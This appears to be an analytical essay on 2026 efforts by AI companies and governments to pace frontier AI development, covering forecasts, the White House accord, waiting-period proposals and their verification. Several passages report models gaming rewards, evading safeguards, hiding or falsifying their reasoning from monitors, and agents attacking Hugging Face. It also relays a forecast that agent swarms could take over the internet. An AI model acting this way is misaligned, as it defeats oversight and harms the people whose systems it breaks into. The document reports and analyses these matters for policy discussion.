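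Their forecasts have been wrong in both directions. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*, a figure they later raised to about 75%. By November they thought the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the same scenario. The group deserves some credit for revising its forecasts so openly, but anyone planning around those forecasts should expect more large revisions.

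A forecast like this can also speed up the race. In Han and colleagues' model, a closer prize increases the temptation to cut corners, so a developer that expects the prize in 2027 has a reason to hurry. The forecasters instead want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. They see the superhuman AI researcher as the start of a period of recursive self-improvement rather than a finish line, and they think companies are not on track to handle that period safely.

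### Employees who doubt that their models can be released

Employees at frontier developers know about models that nobody outside has seen. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on conversations in late November with more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. They said that many employees of the two companies no longer believe the strongest internal models can be safely released, and that those models had been difficult and perhaps impossible to control in tests.

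Part of the problem is reinforcement learning, because a more capable model is better at finding ways to cheat for its rewards, including ways around its safeguards. Developers have tried to catch this by reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts, but the sources said the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version. One researcher expected models smarter than people to be able to "trick us successfully".

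Mills did not conduct a survey, and "many employees" could be a small share of the thousands who work at the two companies. Worried employees have more reason to talk to a reporter than contented ones, and Anthropic probably attracts people who already thought AI was dangerous. But employees who own shares or have signed confidentiality agreements have good reasons to keep quiet, so the doubts may be more common than they appear. The report is good evidence that serious disagreement exists inside both companies, but a poor guide to how many people are on each side.

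The sources also disagreed about what to do. Some thought the control problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. They also debated whether the companies should keep their best models for internal use. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and said the company had delayed pre-training of a recent model to improve security. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

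Anthropic is right about internal use, as the break-in at Hugging Face by an unreleased OpenAI model showed. Keeping models internal could also make the race harder to slow. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the longer a company can use a capability before its rivals find out, the harder it is for all the companies to hold to a safe pace.

### What the public thinks, and what people want done

In surveys between 2023 and 2025, the Pew Research Center found that about half of US adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. The question did not mention a race or the pace of development. Respondents could also have been concerned about lost jobs, electricity bills or extinction, each of which suggests a different policy.

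In surveys over several years, the polling company Ipsos has generally found people in Asia more excited about AI and people in English-speaking countries more nervous. The comparison is rough because Ipsos usually polls online, which in poorer countries tends to reach people who are richer and more urban than average. People who are excited about AI can also want it to develop more slowly. Still, Americans' worry about AI is only weak evidence that people elsewhere would support a slowdown.

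Other answers to the AAAI survey show that people can consider AI risky and still oppose stopping it. zohaibahd reports that 77% of respondents prioritized an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over pursuing AGI, while 70% opposed halting AGI research until it was safe. If the same people answered both questions, at least 47% held both views. The AI Futures Project shares the respondents' concern about risk but wants the pause that most of them opposed.

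People who want a slowdown may also disagree about when it should end. Someone worried about jobs might want it to last until workers have retrained, and an employee worried about control until researchers can tell when a model is deceiving them. These results also don't show how many people would still want their own country or company to slow down if its rivals kept going, which is the choice leaders think they face.

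## The attempts of 2026 to slow down together

In the second half of 2026, the heads of the leading American AI developers publicly asked for a way to slow down together. They had not settled what they were trying to build, so their efforts test whether rivals can agree on a pace of development without agreeing on its goal. By early December, six companies had signed up to the same safety procedures and Anthropic had slowed its own development slightly, but there was still no common limit on pace.

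### The employees' statement and the September essays

In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that capability could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the models. They asked the US government to back international work on the "technical and governance tools" needed to pace automated AI development, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down. People can support that work whether they expect superintelligence next year or think it is decades away, which helps to explain why so many employees of rival companies signed. Amodei signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

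John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, said he had signed partly because the statement helped establish common knowledge that coordination might be necessary. Something is common knowledge when everybody knows it and knows that the others know it too. In a stag hunt, a developer that would like to be careful may still race because it doubts the others, and a public list of names gives it some reason to doubt them less. However, signing takes little effort, and these signatures did not bind the signers' employers.

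The signers also did not say how fast is too fast. *The Pacing of the Frontier* quotes Daniel Eth's reading of the two disputed terms, in which a pause means stepping on the brakes and pacing means not fitting the car with a rocket engine that nobody can turn off. Another commenter quoted there liked the idea but did not know how to measure the speed limit.

Also in July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which gave advocates of slowing down an example that people outside the industry could understand.

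Pachocki warned about scaling at full speed in his September essay *An Alien Mind*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) cited the essay as a sign that recursive self-improvement was starting across the industry. He thought AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mostly because it was helping to build its successors. The Hugging Face attack also worried him. He wrote that within 6 to 12 months, an equally misaligned but more capable swarm of agents might take over the whole internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This forecast is a guess, and it assumes that alignment does not improve while capability does.

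In 2023, Amodei thought a pause made little sense because he could not see what researchers would do with the time. That year's models were too weak to deceive anyone or act alone for long, so studying them would have taught little about strong ones. He now thinks an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. His change of mind fits Gan's model, in which slowing down is worthwhile only if developers learn something about safety in the meantime.

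He proposed three steps, which companies and governments could take in any order:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier developer would give outside evaluators such as METR the kind of access its own employees have. They would check how the company trains its models as well as the finished models, and report incidents. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in the same way. Anthropic committed itself to this step immediately.
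- **Coordination among democracies.** Developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked" progress, with help from governments where the law stood in the way.
- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

None of these steps specifies a capability level at which the pacing would end. They concern how companies compete, and a company could accept all three whether it was aiming for AGI or for something well beyond it.

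### Rivals, courts and governments respond

The other leading chief executives also called for restraint in September, but they disagreed on how to pursue it. Amodei asked the US government for a narrow waiver from antitrust law so that companies could discuss safety, while OpenAI's Sam Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. Basu reports that Altman also postponed OpenAI's sale of shares until the company could "make confident safety decisions". That relieved one source of pressure, but OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion at the same time from private investors, who presumably also want growth.

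Slowing down together carried a real legal risk, because competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to hold back what they sell. Such agreements leave buyers with less for their money. On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Similar public statements by several executives are much less than a signed deal, but the more precisely companies fixed a common speed, the more their agreement would look like a cartel's.

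A shared testing standard is probably easier to defend under antitrust law than a shared release calendar, even though a long enough test can delay a release just as effectively. A law would avoid most of the difficulty, because the companies would be following government rules instead of an agreement among themselves. In November the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about the issue in *AI & Antitrust*. Most of those who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

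President Trump was not receptive at first. The Associated Press reported that he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax" on 14 September, around the time Amodei's essay came out. The administration's main argument against a pause was still Bessent's point about China.

China's response is harder to interpret. In the notes to his second essay, Amodei welcomed the steps that the White House took during a Chinese state visit in September towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline requires China's participation, so Beijing is apparently willing to talk about accidents, but that does not mean either government will slow down. The United States and the Soviet Union kept building missiles after they set up a hotline in 1963, following the Cuban missile crisis.

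### The White House accord

On 29 September, six companies put their names to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *AISN #83* that the title uses "super intelligence" in Trump's broad sense. The six companies could therefore sign the accord without agreeing on what end point the term refers to.

The accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing". Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets them out as follows:

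1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. The company also makes sure that its models do not hack or enter other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that somebody fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
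4. An independent committee of the board oversees all this, receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes what they identify.

None of the layers limits how fast a company can progress. A company could double its rate of progress and still comply fully as long as its controls kept working, so Gan expects no slowdown from the accord.

It is also unclear whether the audits will be demanding. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, objects that the companies can still define the scope and scale of their own oversight (Wheeler, 2026, *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*). An outside auditor can confirm that a control works as the company designed it, even if the design is weak. The accord created no new regulatory requirements, and Trump called it "morally binding" and told the companies to police themselves. His adviser David Sacks treated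 the matter as settled, but Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", and the signatories left room for later laws.

The accord is still some evidence that rivals can agree quickly when they don't have to agree on an end point. It also gives them regular meetings about standards and outside inspection, both of which a limit on the pace of development would need. An auditor who already reads a company's training records could later check whether it is complying with a limit on training. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes the accord as advocating steps similar to his embedded evaluators. That description is generous, because an auditor can satisfy the third layer with much less access than an employee has.

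### Sixty to ninety days, or fourteen

Part 2, published on 30 November, was more specific. Amodei wants a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a more general power to control the pace of frontier development. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that this last power would let the authorities block the training or deployment of a model that reached certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. Amodei still considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable.

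The new idea is Amodei's speed limit, a waiting period, initially of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a significantly more capable frontier model could not help to improve later frontier models. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Amodei proposed a wait because there is no natural place to draw a line between acceptable and dangerous uses of AI in AI development. Companies have used models for years to filter data and make their chips run more efficiently, which nobody finds alarming. At the other extreme, a model might build its successor, which builds the next, with no human understanding any of it. Meanwhile, Anthropic will, "as an experiment", wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier.

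Microsoft and OpenAI reached a similar outcome with their AGI clause, setting dates because they could not define the arrival of AGI.

How much would such a wait slow things down? Less than its length, because a developer can go on using its previous model for research. If the new model would make research *f* times as fast as the old one, a wait of *w* days costs

*w* × (1 − 1/*f*)

days of progress. With invented values of *f*:

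| Research speed with the new model, compared with the old | Lost to a 14-day wait | Lost to a 60-day wait | Lost to a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 2 days | 10 days | 15 days |
| 2 times | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 10 times | 13 days | 54 days | 81 days |

So the rule causes little delay while each model is a modest improvement on the last, but the delay approaches the full length of the wait when AI research is running away. This is useful in a race with no agreed end point, because nobody has to predict where the runaway begins. The effect also depends on how often new models arrive. OpenAI released two versions of Astra 75 days apart. A developer that finished a new frontier model every 75 days would have to keep its newest model out of capability research for about a fifth of the time under a 14-day wait, and four fifths under a 60-day wait. Under a 90-day wait,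 each model would still be barred from that research when its successor was ready.

Anthropic also delayed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei explaining that the company wanted better security for its model weights and better alignment, and that no incident had prompted the decision. He calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

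The top score on Epoch AI's scale has been rising by about 14 points a year, or about 1.6 points every six weeks. Anthropic led OpenAI by five points when it released Fable 5.2, so the six-week delay could erase about a third of that lead. The actual loss is probably smaller, because most of a developer's research compute goes to things other than final training runs, and its staff can continue experiments and reinforcement learning while the big run waits. But a commenter on StanislavKrym's post notes that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety, which could slow it more than the delay does.

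Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading that day, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. This is weak evidence against the idea that investors will punish any company that slows down, because it covers only one morning and some buyers may have thought that regulation would benefit Anthropic.

### What a speed limit needs when there is no finish line

Before any of this, Anthropic had suggested a "global coordination mechanism" for slowing or even pausing AI, loosely modelled on treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles. According to Scientific American, the company made this conditional on the leading laboratories taking part and having a credible way to show that they had slowed down.

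The 1987 ban on land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres is a useful precedent. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to it while disagreeing about nearly everything else, including what the missiles were for, and inspectors watched the existing missiles being destroyed. The two governments did not need a shared purpose because inspectors could count missiles and the ban defined its limits in kilometres. They also agreed on zero, so they never had to decide when building could start again. An agreement on AI would need substitutes for the countable objects, the measurable boundary and the limit of zero.

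It would need a trigger that everybody can measure. "A dangerous level of capability" is too vague, as Anthropic discovered when it tried to keep its promise to pause and could not tell whether its models had reached that level. "A significantly more capable model" is better but still needs a number. If the wait applied to any model three points above the previous best on an agreed index, a developer could advance two points at a time and never wait, unless the rule measured each model against the last one that had completed its full wait.

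In the climate experiments, groups cooperated when they knew the threshold, and negotiators can always set a numerical limit that everyone knows. But crossing the threshold in those experiments brought a real loss. A developer that crosses a limit chosen for convenience may lose nothing, so negotiators would have to add a penalty.

The agreement also has to limit something that people can count, such as days, chips or training operations, and someone outside the company has to do the counting. METR's 11 weeks inside Anthropic suggest that a developer will let outsiders see a good deal but will not let them publish most of it. This may be tolerable for pacing, because a rival needs to know only whether Anthropic kept to the limit, not how it trains its models. The rival has to hear this from someone it trusts, and soon enough to respond, since the threat of retaliation weakens when an advance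 stays hidden for long.

The rule for resuming deserves the most thought because it raises the problem of the undefined end point again. Nobody can dispute when a fixed wait ends, but it ends even if the model has turned out to be dangerous. Letting a developer resume only once it shows that its safety work has caught up protects people better, but it requires agreement on how much safety is enough, which is about as hard as agreeing on a definition of AGI. A company that expects never to pass also has a strong incentive to cheat or leave. Amodei's version is a compromise: the wait ends on a set date unless an agency extends it. The agency would still need grounds for an extension, but only in those exceptional cases.

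Time is also short. After the US Congress passes a law, an agency needs money and staff before it can begin writing rules, and writing them often takes a year or more. The AI Futures Project's forecasters expect superhuman AI researchers in 2027. If they are even roughly right, a legal waiting period might take effect after the acceleration it was meant to restrain, with only voluntary steps in place until then.

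### Compute, capability or AI-run research

A common rule could limit the compute that developers use, the capability of their models, or the research that the models do.

| Limit on | What inspectors would check | How a developer could evade it |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Chips, electricity and the size of training runs | Divide a run between sites, or get more from each chip |
| Capability | Scores on agreed tests | Test the model without its best tools, or advance in small steps |
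| AI-run research | Records of which model did which work | Call capability research something else, or use a slightly weaker model |

Compute is the easiest to verify from outside, because a data centre big enough for a frontier training run is hard to hide. But compute accounts for a shrinking share of progress. In Cotra's rough breakdown of progress at Anthropic, the pace has doubled from 1 to 2, with extra compute contributing 0.5 and better algorithms 1.5. If a rule froze everyone's compute and algorithms kept improving at that rate, progress would continue at 1.5, still faster than before the acceleration. Algorithms would improve more slowly under such a rule, since researchers need compute for their experiments, but a cap on chips would still slow progress less than its supporters might hope.

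A limit on capability targets what people are worried about, but it depends on tests. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 ranged from 5.3 to 66 hours, so nobody could have said whether the model exceeded a limit of 20 hours. Even an honest developer can underestimate its own model, as Anthropic did when it left basic techniques out of its tests, and an inspector would struggle to tell such a mistake from cheating.

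Limiting AI-run research would directly address the feedback that Amodei fears, but it is also the hardest limit to define. Anthropic reports that its engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, so a ban on all help from AI would change how the whole company works. It would also restrict safety research. In one project described in *should we pace ai self improvement*, Anthropic's models worked on an open problem in AI safety and achieved a 97% improvement in performance, against 23% for two human researchers with a similar amount of time. Stopping that kind of work would defeat the purpose of slowing down. Anthropic's 14-day rule therefore covers only research aimed at improving capabilities. Somebody has to decide what the aim is, which is difficult because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and a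 better product.

Only a person inside the company could police that distinction. For American developers with embedded evaluators, a limit on AI-run research, triggered by a capability test, is probably the best of the three. The United States and China are unlikely to let each other's evaluators work in their laboratories, so chips may be the only thing inspectors could count.

### The objections

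Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, thinks Anthropic's steps are absurdly small. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he assumes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of recursive self-improvement from the loss of control. Six waits of 14 days would then delay the loss of control by 84 days, if no progress at all occurred during the waits. If each new model doubled the speed of research, the formula above would give only 42 days.

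He compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. Amodei's first essay sounded to him like a proposal to slow to 50, and the second sounds more like 85, but he wants the car to stop. He argues that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, whether or not its competitors do the same.

He is right about the 14 days, which can hardly affect the risk directly. They may be a useful trial if evaluators learn from them how to check a longer wait. But Anthropic itself suggests that the law should require a wait four to six times as long, and the only thing stopping it from waiting that long now is that it would lose ground to rivals. It is less clear that Anthropic should stop altogether. In Gan's model, one developer that nearly stops lowers the danger but leaves most of it in place. Supporters of stopping alone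 also expect the shock to push governments to act. Nobody has tried it, so there is little evidence either way. Slowing the car in the fog helps only if the driver can see further by the time it nears the edge, and Amodei's case depends on alignment research making that possible.

Another complaint, similar to Karpf's about Amodei's proposed rules, is that pacing would favor the companies already ahead. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that he did not think Anthropic's earlier appeal was "a genuine call to slow down". The complaint has some merit, because audits and embedded evaluators cost a small company proportionally more than a large one, and a freeze on compute would preserve today's ranking.

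The waiting period, however, works against the leader. It applies to models that advance the frontier, so a developer that is catching up can start using its newest model immediately while the leader waits. A company that wanted only to protect its lead would have chosen a different rule. If the leader's advantage shrinks, so does the reward for getting ahead, which in Gan's model is a large part of why developers hurry.

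The most influential objection in Washington is that China would not be bound. If pacing slowed American progress by a quarter and Chinese developers kept up their present speed, a seven-month lead would last about 28 months. But some Chinese progress comes from copying American models. If half of it did (an invented share), Chinese developers would slow down by an eighth, and the lead would last nearly five years. Amodei would also keep the export controls on chips, which should extend the lead further. The United States could therefore slow down modestly for a while without losing its lead, even if China did not take part. A complete stop would end the lead in seven months if Chinese developers could keep going at full speed by themselves.

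Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, responded to the employees' statement by saying that pacing "works only if it is done internationally". He is probably right over the longer term, and China would then care a great deal about the form of the limit. It has about a seventh of America's computing power, so it would have little reason to accept a freeze on chips that made this ratio permanent. A waiting period would hardly constrain it today, because Chinese models rarely advance the frontier. For the same reason, a Chinese promise to observe one would mean little until China's developers had caught up.
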